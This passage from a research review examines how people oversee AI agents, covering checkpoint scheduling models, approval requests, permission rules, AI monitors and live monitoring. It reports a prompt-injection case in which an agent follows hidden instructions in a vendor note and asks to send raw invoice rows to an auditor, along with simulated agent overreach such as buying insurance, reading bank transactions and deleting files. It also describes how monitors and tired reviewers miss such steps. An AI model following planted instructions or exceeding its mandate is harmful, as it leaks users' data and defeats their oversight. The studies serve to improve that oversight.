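Researchers who use agents in their own work often return to far longer runs. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose runs lasted from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. All of them had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 items instead of 2,000. Another found that one wrong condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because someone who knew the field found the result suspicious.

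Atlas, the system they built in response, displays a finished run as a tree. The research question is at the root, and the branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its reasons. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on questions of their own, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat log and a file viewer. The agent had worked for an average of 84 minutes on each run and left behind about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. Participants rated Atlas much higher for showing what the agent had decided (median 6.0 versus 3.8), and 13 of the 14 found reviewing in Atlas less work.

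The chat log in the ordinary workspace contained the same abandoned directions, but people could not find the important parts of it, and some spoke as if they had no history. A reviewer who seems to lack the history of a run may therefore only need a better way to search it.

However, Suh and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood the run, not how many errors they caught. The third Magentic-UI study gives reason not to treat the two as the same. The best sign that Atlas exposes errors comes from a week in which six of the participants used it freely. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then learned from the tree that the agent had never retrieved the intended dataset.

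In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs that contained mistakes, either in the original request or in the agent's work. They detected errors better with a diagram of the run than in a prompt-only condition. Flowcharts did poorly in the Magentic-UI study, but it compared them with other summaries, so a flowchart may still be better than nothing. The diagram was not enough by itself, since participants succeeded mainly when they cross-checked several sources of evidence.

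The officer could ask another AI system to pick out the choices he ought to know about, instead of searching the trace himself. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AgentMonBench, a benchmark for AI monitors in software engineering. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user eventually objected to one of the agent's decisions. In one example, the agent's clean-up at the end of a session risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. The monitor sees the session up to just before the objection, and has to identify the decision and cite the one or two passages that prove it.

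Eight models that read the raw record cited at least one of the right passages in 34 to 55 percent of sessions. Sun and colleagues then grouped each request in the record with the agent's actions and response, and the range rose to 37 to 61 percent. Newer models may do better.

False alarms were also common. In another test, three of the models checked 100 sessions, half of which contained a decision worth reporting. Given the raw record, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90 percent of the sessions with such a decision and 88 percent of those without one. An officer would soon learn to ignore such a monitor. GLM-5.3 did better with the organised record, flagging 54 and 16 percent, but it still missed almost half of the decisions.

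No people acted as reviewers in these tests, so the scores do not measure how well a person would find the same decisions. The sessions also contain only choices that a user eventually noticed and disliked, so they leave out the choices nobody ever noticed, which worry the officer most.

### What involvement during the run could cure

These reviews failed for three reasons. Some reviewers lacked the history of the run or could not find it, many did not look for the right evidence, and some lacked the skill to judge what they saw. The last two overlap, because knowing what to look for is partly a skill. Being involved during the run would help with some of these problems more than others.

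Neither Dissanayake and colleagues nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues included a group that checked the agent's work step by step, so how much such checking would help can only be inferred. Measuring the difference directly would require experiments that compare checks during a run with a check at the end.

Involving reviewers while the agent works is most likely to help when their problem is not knowing the history of the task. At step 4, the officer would have the British file and the script in front of him. At the end, he has to know that step 4 is worth finding. The participant who happened to look up while Magentic-UI was pricing aquarium tickets had the same advantage of seeing the step as it happened. One of the researchers who tried Atlas asked for checkpoints before the agent made important decisions.

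Sun and colleagues give a small example of what such a checkpoint could do. They asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to choose the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, without saying what "best" meant. One setting had higher overall accuracy, while the other found every item in the target category. Without a review procedure, Codex chose overall accuracy and mentioned this assumption only when it had finished. With one, it asked the user before choosing. Each version was run only once, but in this example a person could answer the agent's question without studying a script, because the agent had already laid out the alternatives.

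But people can also recover much of the history afterwards, if somebody displays it well and the agent has done nothing irreversible. Having the whole history is not enough, though. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had only one short function to check, rather than a long run to reconstruct, and could open the full list of requirements at any time. They still left 61 percent of the silent defects in place.

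That experiment closely resembles the approval of a single step, since a person looks at one small piece of an agent's work and decides whether to accept it. Its results therefore count against the hope that dividing a long run into pieces will lead people to look for the right evidence. Fewer things can go wrong in a shorter piece, and the officer has less to consider in a script that combines five files than in a whole workbook, but it still has to occur to him to check the currencies.

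Taking part in the run also doesn't guarantee that people look at what matters. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and her co-authors interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described long exchanges of mostly answering "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this", without paying attention to what the agent was doing. The researchers suggest that systems should make clear what a passed check establishes and which requirements nobody has tested. For the officer, the system could include a note that no check had compared the currencies of the five files. He could use this note equally well at step 4 or at the end.

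Involving a person during a single run can help least when that person lacks the skill to judge the work. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written statements about what a piece of code does. The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct statements accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. The programmers were already judging small items one at a time, so breaking the work into steps would not have helped them.

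Checking the steps can require more skill than checking the result. The officer knows his company's branches, so he can tell whether the British sales figure is plausible, but if he can't read Python, he can't tell whether the script at step 4 converts that figure.

Correcting a step takes even more skill. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to fix a silent defect in four of the 30 cases where they had recognised it after testing for it. The three people who noticed the estimated price at the aquarium also failed to reach the right answer. An officer who interrupts the run because the British figures look odd must still work out why. If he guesses that some sales are missing and tells the agent to look for them, the amounts in pounds will remain uncorrected.

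## When to check: a cost model and its test

An agent can also stop partway through a run, at a checkpoint, so that a person can check its work so far. If the finance officer's agent stopped after every step, he would spend much of the run confirming work that was fine. If it stopped only at the end, he might find that a mistake at step 4 had spoiled the 36 steps after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, presented at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to look for the schedule between these extremes that gets a task done correctly in the least time. They also tested the model's schedules in an experiment with 48 people.

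### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip, filling an online shopping cart and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants usually dealt with a faulty run in the same four stages. The officer would confirm the result by comparing the memo with what he expected. If it looked wrong, he would diagnose the problem by checking the steps from the start until he found the first faulty one. He would correct that step by telling the agent that the British amounts are in pounds. The agent would then redo the run from step 4 while he waited.

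With a checkpoint after step 5, he would have at most five steps to look through, and the agent would redo two steps instead of 37. But he would have one more interruption in every run, even when nothing goes wrong.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Six said that being able to interrupt an agent at any time did not help much, because they did not know when to look. But one said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

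### The expected time to finish

Suppose a run has $N$ steps. The user has verified everything up to step $i$, and the agent will next stop after step $j$. In slightly simplified notation, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the expected time from there to the end of the task is:

$$T_{i,j} = c_j + P_{i,j}\,V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_{i,m}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + V_{m-1}\right)$$

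- $c_j$ is the time the user needs to confirm the work at the checkpoint after step $j$.
- $p_k$ is the probability that the agent carries out step $k$ correctly.
- $P_{i,j}$ is the probability that all the steps from $i+1$ to $j$ are correct, which is $p_{i+1} \times \dots \times p_j$.
- $F_{i,m}$ is the probability that the first mistake is at step $m$, which is $p_{i+1} \times \dots \times p_{m-1} \times (1-p_m)$.
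- $d_k$ is the time to inspect step $k$ during diagnosis.
- $f_m$ is the time to tell the agent how to correct step $m$.
- $r_k$ is the time the agent takes to redo step $k$.
- $V_j$ is the expected time to finish from step $j$ if the user chooses the best next checkpoint, so it is the smallest value of $T_{j,k}$ over all later steps $k$. $V_N$ is zero.

The user spends $c_j$ whatever he finds. If everything is correct, he continues from step $j$. If not, he inspects the steps one by one up to the first mistake at step $m$ and corrects it, and the agent redoes everything from $m$ to $j$. The calculation then continues from step $m-1$, because the agent may get step $m$ wrong again. The formula omits the time the agent needs for its first attempt, which is the same under every schedule.

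In the paper's example, a run has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Correction time can be left out because the user has to correct every mistake no matter when he finds it.

There is always a check at the end, so the calculation works backwards from there. If the user has verified step 4, only step 5 remains, and $V_4 = 1 + 0.15(1 + 1 + V_4)$, which gives 1.53 units. If he has verified step 3, he can check after step 4 and again after step 5, which takes 3.06 units on average. Or he can let the agent do both steps first:

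$$V_3 = 1 + 0.15(1 + 2 + V_3) + 0.1275(2 + 1 + V_4) = 2.39$$

Here 0.15 is the probability that step 4 goes wrong, and 0.1275 is the probability that step 4 is right and step 5 goes wrong. One check is quicker because a mistake in such a short stretch takes little time to find and correct. The same calculation for the earlier steps gives the full schedule.

| Verified so far | Best next check | Expected time to finish |
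|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After step 2 | 7.5 |
| Step 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| Steps 1 to 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |

If the agent makes no mistakes, the user checks twice, after steps 2 and 5. This schedule takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The early check is worthwhile because the agent gets both of the first two steps right only 49 percent of the time.

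The formula counts only time, so a wrong chart and an email with wrong figures to all five branches would count the same if they took equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other costs and requiring a checkpoint before any high-stakes action, no matter how accurate the agent is. Dong, Hu and colleagues propose a different rule in *Value of Information*, under which an agent asks its user a question if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the effort of giving it.

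### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules with a simulated agent whose speed and mistakes they controlled. It filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played the cooking game Overcooked. The researchers modelled its mistakes on those of real agents, such as failing to replace an item that was out of stock. Each participant supervised the agent twice on each task, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. All six trials contained a mistake, and a seventh contained none, so that participants would not expect one every time.

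With checkpoints, participants took an average of 229 seconds per task instead of 265, a saving of 13.54 percent.

| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

How much time checkpoints saved depended heavily on when the mistake came. They cut the time by about 29 percent when it came early, but by only about 2 percent when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5 percent, because the earlier checks had found nothing and the agent had little to redo with or without checkpoints.

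The agent's own work took up 78 percent of the total time, and most of the saving came from having less of it to redo. An officer who answers emails while the agent works would therefore gain less than the average suggests. He would also have to be at his desk whenever the agent stopped. The model does not count the time an agent spends waiting for its user to return, or the user's effort in switching to its work from something else. Participants may not have waited through all the time included in the results, since seven trials of about four minutes each would take nearly half an hour, and the sessions lasted about 15 minutes.

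The 13.54 percent figure also comes only from trials with a mistake. At the accuracies in the table, roughly a third of runs would have no mistakes, and in those runs checkpoints only add time. The average saving over all runs would be smaller, unless real mistakes come earlier than the simulated ones.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Also, 81 percent agreed that checkpoints reduced errors, and 77 percent disagreed that they disrupted the task. Participants gave these opinions after a short session with an agent that nearly always made a mistake. People might well be less patient with checkpoints that rarely find anything.

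Zhou and colleagues had no group check every step, and they tested frequent checking only in a computer simulation that placed checkpoints at random. In the simulation, very few or very many checks took longer than a moderate number. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checks. The number of checks evidently matters more than their exact position when all the steps are equally reliable, as they were here.

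The experiment did not measure situation awareness or skill either, so it leaves open whether checkpoints keep people in the loop. Participants spent 38 percent less time on each confirmation with checkpoints, because they had only the latest steps to consider. The shorter time could mean that they understood those steps more easily or that they looked at them less carefully.

### How agents' mistakes develop

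Checkpoints help most when mistakes come early, and there is some evidence that real agents often make early mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents and trace each failure to its origin. The median fault occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. In a 40-step run, 18 percent is around step 7, so the officer's mistake at step 4 is fairly typical.

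In 72 percent of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of these cases no agent acted on it. A person at a checkpoint would therefore have had evidence to find. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again, so the user would have had to say what to change.

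Wang and colleagues studied only runs that failed, so their sample leaves out the mistakes that agents corrected themselves. Zhou and colleagues' model also leaves them out, because it treats every step after a mistake as wrong until the user steps in. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents already change course mid-task without being told to. If the officer's agent would have noticed the pounds at step 6, a check after step 5 would have saved him very little.

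Errors can also lead to further errors, which the model's separate success probabilities do not capture. Wang and colleagues cite figures for the coding agent SWE-agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time overall but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. Part of the difference may come from harder tasks, which produce more failed edits.

It is hard to establish whether agents fail at a steady rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant failure rate fitted the results on one set of tasks, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues assume. Ord later concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that results from many tasks cannot show whether it does. Agents fail sooner on hard tasks, so the runs that last are mostly on easier ones, and the failure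 rate can appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Running the same task repeatedly would give better evidence.

An agent's confidence is a poor substitute for these missing probabilities. In *Last Step Matters*, flagging runs where the agent's confidence was below 0.9 halfway through the task caught 96 percent of the runs that went on to fail. But only 64 percent of the flagged runs failed, barely above the 62 percent failure rate for all runs. A system that stopped for a check whenever confidence fell below 0.9 would therefore stop in nearly every run.

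### When the user misses the mistake

Zhou and colleagues also assume that the user recognises a mistake whenever the agent asks about it. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the user doesn't know the task well and so has to go through the steps from the beginning. Someone who knows too little to guess where the fault is will sometimes miss it even when looking at it. In 5 of the 40 trials in their first study, participants failed to identify an error. In 3 of these, they had seen that the result was wrong but overlooked the first mistake, because the agent had carried on and they expected it to correct itself.

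A checkpoint can make a missed mistake harder to find. In the model, once the user confirms a checkpoint, every earlier step counts as correct, and any later search starts from that checkpoint. If the officer confirms the work after step 5 without thinking about currencies, and at the end wonders why the British bar is so short, he will start his search at step 6.

The same problem affects a feature that Zhou and colleagues propose for real use, in which software raises its estimate of a step's accuracy after each success and lowers it after each failure. If the officer overlooks a mistake, the software will presumably record a success. It would then schedule fewer checks on the kind of step where he tends to miss mistakes.

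A simple calculation, not in Zhou and colleagues' paper, shows how much depends on perfect detection. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, and that the user always fixes what he catches. About 40 percent of runs will contain at least one mistake ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). If a single check at the end catches 60 percent of the faulty results, about 16 percent of runs will end with an undetected error.

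Suppose he instead checks every step and catches a proportion $q$ of the mistakes. Each step then leaves an undetected error with probability $0.05(1-q)$, and the chance of at least one in the whole run is $1 - (1 - 0.05(1-q))^{10}$.

| Checks | Proportion caught | Runs with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|
| One at the end | 60% | 16% |
| One after every step | 40% | 26% |
| One after every step | 65% | 16% |
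| One after every step | 80% | 10% |

Ten checks therefore do better than one only if each catches more than about 65 percent of the mistakes. The threshold is slightly higher than 60 percent because some runs contain two or more mistakes, and the user has to catch each one separately. The example favors the final check here because it assumes that a user who notices a faulty result will repair everything in it.

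These rates are plausible. Reviewers caught 39 to 65 percent of the web agent's wrong answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39 percent of the silent defects. But the rates could just as easily favour checking the steps. The officer might notice the pounds nine times out of ten with the British file open, but only once in five from the memo alone. Experiments have measured how often people catch errors in approval requests, and these rates matter more to the choice of when to check than the number of checks.

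The user can also combine the two kinds of check. If he caught 40 percent of the mistakes at the steps and then 60 percent of the remaining faulty results, about 10.5 percent of runs would end with an undetected error. In practice, he might read the final result less carefully because he had already approved everything in it.

More checks may also make each check less reliable. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who checks perfectly up to a certain number of requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. The requests came from a set of 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which Turan labelled as needing approval or as too dangerous to allow. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 requests and the software referred every action, 57 percent of these 83 got through. When the software referred only 64 percent of the actions, 42 percent of the 83 got through, even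 though some now bypassed the reviewer.

Turan points out that this pattern follows directly from the fatigue built into the simulation. The simulated reviewer was not calibrated against real people, who may tire more slowly but also make mistakes when they are fresh. Still, the simulation shows that a schedule can be worse than a less demanding one even when every request serves a purpose.

### More reliable agents, fewer checks

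Zhou and colleagues also varied the agent's accuracy in a simulated 16-step task. When each step was 70 percent reliable or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. Above 80 percent, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99 percent only the final one remained. The five-step example follows the same pattern. If every step were 95 percent reliable, a single check at the end would take 2.8 units on average, and any earlier check would add time.

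In a long run with equally reliable steps, a rough approximation (again not from the paper) gives the best number of steps between checks as

$$L \approx \sqrt{\frac{2c}{e(d+r)}}$$

where $e$ is the probability that a step goes wrong, and $c$, $d$ and $r$ are the times to confirm a checkpoint, inspect a step and redo a step. A longer gap means fewer confirmations, but more to inspect and redo after a mistake. The paper's simulation used 10 seconds for a confirmation, 3 for an inspection and 10 for redoing a step. With these times, an agent that makes fewer mistakes gets fewer checks, and a smaller share of those checks finds anything.

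| Accuracy per step | Steps between checks | Checks that have a mistake to find |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | About 4 | 1 in 3 |
| 99% | About 12 | 1 in 9 |
| 99.9% | About 39 | 1 in 26 |

At 99.9 percent, the officer would check his 40-step run roughly once, at the end, and would usually find nothing wrong.

The accuracies in the experiment, from 87.5 to 93 percent, describe agents that are now out of date. Zhou and colleagues compared them with success rates of about 30 percent on benchmarks with many steps, since an agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes ten steps without error about 35 percent of the time. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a ranking of agents on computer tasks, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86 percent. If every task took ten steps, that would mean about 98.5 percent accuracy per step, though real tasks vary in length.

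Checkpoints can still be useful on longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98.5 percent of the time would complete 40 steps without a mistake only about 55 percent of the time. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, Steel.dev lists a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, as fully completing 41.7 percent of tasks, in a run with modified tasks and grading. Users who give better agents longer tasks may therefore have about as many checkpoints per run as before, with much more work to judge at each one.

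These wider gaps between checks bring back Bainbridge's irony. As the agent improves, the officer checks its runs less often and gets less practice at finding mistakes. Mistakes also become rarer at the points he checks, and people are more likely to miss rare targets. The model leaves out both effects because it assumes that its user never misses a mistake, however long ago he last found one.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reaches a related result with an economic model of an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker. Skilled staff add little while a very good checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for their practice. In one illustration, an organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works but only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. With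 the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent.

Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate how fast real people lose skill. The managers in their model foresee the loss and accept it because practice costs money, so better forecasting would not solve the problem. Gan and Gan instead consider requiring the organisation to always be able to catch at least half the errors when the checker fails. Meeting this standard raises costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker.

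A checkpoint schedule could have a similar minimum, such as one check in every run or one step a week that the officer does by hand. Zhou and colleagues expect that, as agents improve, checks will serve less to catch frequent errors and more to keep users' trust accurate. Their formula doesn't count that benefit, so a schedule that minimises time will leave such checks out.

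## Experiments on approving and steering agents step by step

In the ten-step example, checking every step does better than a single check at the end only if each check catches more than about 65 percent of the mistakes. Whether people reach that rate when approving an agent's actions depends on what the approval request tells them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, collected 960 decisions from 80 volunteers who approved or refused an agent's proposed actions. Half of the actions broke a restriction set by the user. With an ordinary request, people approved 55.0 percent of these unsafe actions, so they caught fewer than half. When the request came with a full log of the run, they approved 32.5 percent.

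### How a harmless step completes a forbidden sequence

In the study's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor the summary totals only. The run then goes wrong in three steps:

1. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains hidden instructions.
2. Following these instructions, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
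3. It asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user wanted the auditor to get only totals, but the agent asks to send a file containing the invoice rows themselves. The request looks normal because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a person can recognise only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

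Approving the earlier steps might not have helped. Copying rows into a file does no harm while the file stays where it is, so a user who judged that step by itself would have had little reason to refuse it. The user would have had to remember the copying when the agent asked to send the file. That takes what Bainbridge called working storage, a running picture of the process.

The branch comparison could end similarly. If the agent asks at step 40 to email the memo to the managing director, the request will look harmless to the finance officer because the fault occurred at step 4.

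### What the request shows

Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people different versions of the request. The first was a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequences. In the invoice case, it quoted the user's restriction and stated, just above the buttons, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now transfer it to the approved auditor. People still had to work out for themselves that this broke the restriction.

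| Request | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the history at all. It is uncertain whether the summary was better than the log, because the difference was only 10 unsafe approvals (29 out of 120 with the summary and 39 out of 120 with the log). After adjustment for the task, its length and the order of the decisions, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

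The summary had no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with either version. They also did not reliably catch local violations, which were visible in the request, and approved 10 of 40 even with the full log.

Better requests take longer to answer. At these median times, the officer would need about 11 minutes to answer forty short requests, 26 minutes for forty with a log, and 22 minutes for forty with a summary. Participants also rated both longer versions as considerably more demanding.

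Participants with the summary also refused more legitimate actions, 17 of 120, compared with 10 for those with the short description. That refusal rate may be acceptable when half of all requests are unsafe. But if only one request in a hundred were unsafe and people kept refusing at the same rates, about 95 percent of their refusals would block legitimate work. In practice, they would probably refuse less often, even when an action was unsafe, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

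Each decision belonged to a separate scenario, so the participants had not followed the earlier steps as they happened. The experiment therefore shows what information a request must include for someone with no understanding of the run, but not whether people would gain that understanding by approving each step in turn.

The experiment also included only correct summaries, so it cannot show whether people would notice a wrong one. In real use, software would have to trace where each file came from. In a separate test on 120 unsafe actions, the researchers' software recognised 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six.

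The same software stopped most unsafe actions without human input. The researchers set it to block whatever it flagged or could not assess, and ran two agents through 120 attacks each. One agent then carried out 6 unsafe actions instead of 52, and the other 7 instead of 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The volunteers judged different scenarios, so their rates are not directly comparable with these. Still, there is little reason to rely on a user's attention to enforce a clear restriction that he has written down. The finance officer never wrote that all amounts must be in one currency, so the software has no rule against which to check the unconverted pounds.

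### Approving every action or writing rules in advance

People could avoid a long series of approval requests by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day, in which it took 18 actions while handling email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For instance, the agent tried to add travel insurance for $12, read recent bank transactions and permanently delete an old timesheet.

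One group approved or refused every action. A language model reviewed the actions for another group and referred the doubtful ones to the participants. The remaining participants wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
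|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Approving every action blocked the most overreach and the rules blocked the least, with an adjusted gap of 20.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules also blocked less than automated review did, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

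The rules did badly mainly because they settled few decisions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they had to decide during the day, and they usually said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. For actions that touched private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" because they could not know in advance which cases would come up. All of these actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any useful work.

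It is less clear why this group approved so many of the requests it saw. Selection may be part of the reason. People who chose "never" blocked some actions before any request appeared, and those who still got requests may have been more permissive. Selection cannot be the whole explanation, since the 39.6 percent includes the automatic blocks. Yan added participants to the rules group after the first round of random assignment, but first-round participants alone showed a similar gap.

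The automated review was a small test of whether people answer better when they get fewer requests. The model referred all seven overreach actions and three others, so these participants answered 10 requests instead of 18 and should have refused most of them. They still approved slightly more overreach than those who answered all 18. Eighteen requests in a few minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so this is not evidence against approval fatigue, but it suggests that shortening the list is not enough to make people check it better.

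Approving overreach is also not always a mistake. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad that it did. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They evidently read the requests and distinguished between them, although they spent only about eight seconds on each action. They could do this because each request plainly described an action that most people have an opinion about. It is much harder to form an opinion about a script that combines five sales files.

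Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, and their ratings did not differ reliably between groups. The ratings therefore did not indicate how much overreach participants stopped.

### Taking part in the plan and its execution

Someone who can only approve an agent's proposals cannot improve a bad one. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave some of their 248 participants a way to improve the agent's proposals. Each participant used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including setting alarms, booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent, which ran on the now outdated model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action.

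The experiment had four groups. One let the agent plan and act alone. Another could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the plan before the agent began. A third could not change the plan but saw each action before the agent carried it out. These participants could let it proceed, tell the agent what to change, or choose a different action and fill in the details by hand. The fourth group could both edit the plan and oversee each action in this way. Because everyone who oversaw the actions could both approve and change them, the experiment cannot separate the effects of approval and intervention.

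Of the 124 people involved in the execution, 114 corrected the agent at least once. They specified an action by hand 445 times and gave written feedback 254 times, which suggests that many found it easier to do a step themselves than to explain it. But they did not get reliably better results overall.

| Share of correct results | No involvement | Execution only | Plan only | Plan and execution |
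|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The trip task shows most clearly that intervening at a step can help. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants who were involved in the execution could see and change that choice, and many more of them got the right itinerary than participants who were not involved. Even so, more than three-quarters of them ended up with a wrong one. To notice the mismatch, they had to compare the itinerary with the task description, but they could approve the action without doing so.

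In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. Participants who saw the actions but could not edit the plan had no way to add a step once the agent had started, so they could not fix this. Some of those who could edit the plan fixed it, but most did not recognise the problem.

The alarm task began with a perfect plan, and people who could edit it often made it worse. A better agent would produce more plans like this one, so people would have fewer errors to correct and, unless they can tell sound work from errors, more chances to make a good plan worse.

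He and colleagues asked participants after each stage whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as well calibrated if people trusted good work and distrusted flawed work. Trust in plans was well calibrated about half the time in every group, and trust in execution about two-thirds of the time. Involvement did not improve either figure. On the three tasks that began with a flawed plan, only 3 to 27 percent of participants judged the plan correctly, depending on the task and the group. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

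Participants who took part in planning and execution also reported a higher workload. They were less confident in the stage they had been involved in, but their trust was no better matched to the quality of the work.

### Watching with the power to interrupt

When an agent does not stop for approval, the person has to decide when to look closely. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of live monitoring on web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for instance with pre-ticked options or confusingly worded questions. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw an agent, OpenAI's Operator, on eight others by watching a recording of it at work. They could pause the recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip it to signal disagreement.

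The researchers write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the rates they report show an improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two. The largest improvement came with pre-selected settings. People avoided harm from these 33 percent of the time when working alone and 80 percent when overseeing the agent. On a page that forced visitors to register, the rate fell from 40 to 25 percent.

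The agent may have contributed as much to the improvement as the person watching it. Tang and colleagues compared people working alone with people overseeing an agent, and they had chosen the agent that avoided the most manipulation in an earlier test. Participants also often ended a task at the first sign of something unexpected, such as the agent failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, which protected them from manipulation they had not identified. They were watching recordings, so they lost nothing by skipping one, but a user who stops a real agent has to finish the job some other way.

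Participants looked at less of the page when overseeing the agent. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected or the tab it had opened. One said that the agent had clicked on a product for them and that they "did not even see other ones". Participants later reported noticing no manipulation in 66 percent of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59 percent of those they did alone. The difference is small for a study of 22 people, but it fits their descriptions of what they had looked at.

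The display made the agent harder to follow. It showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another, and eight participants described switching between them. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. An officer who watches his agent load the British sales file may likewise need all his attention to work out what the agent is doing, leaving none for the amounts in the file.

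Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. This is an advantage of step approval over live monitoring, because people know when to look. However, the request does not draw their attention to anything outside the agent's chosen path, such as a cheaper product on the same page.

### When people step in

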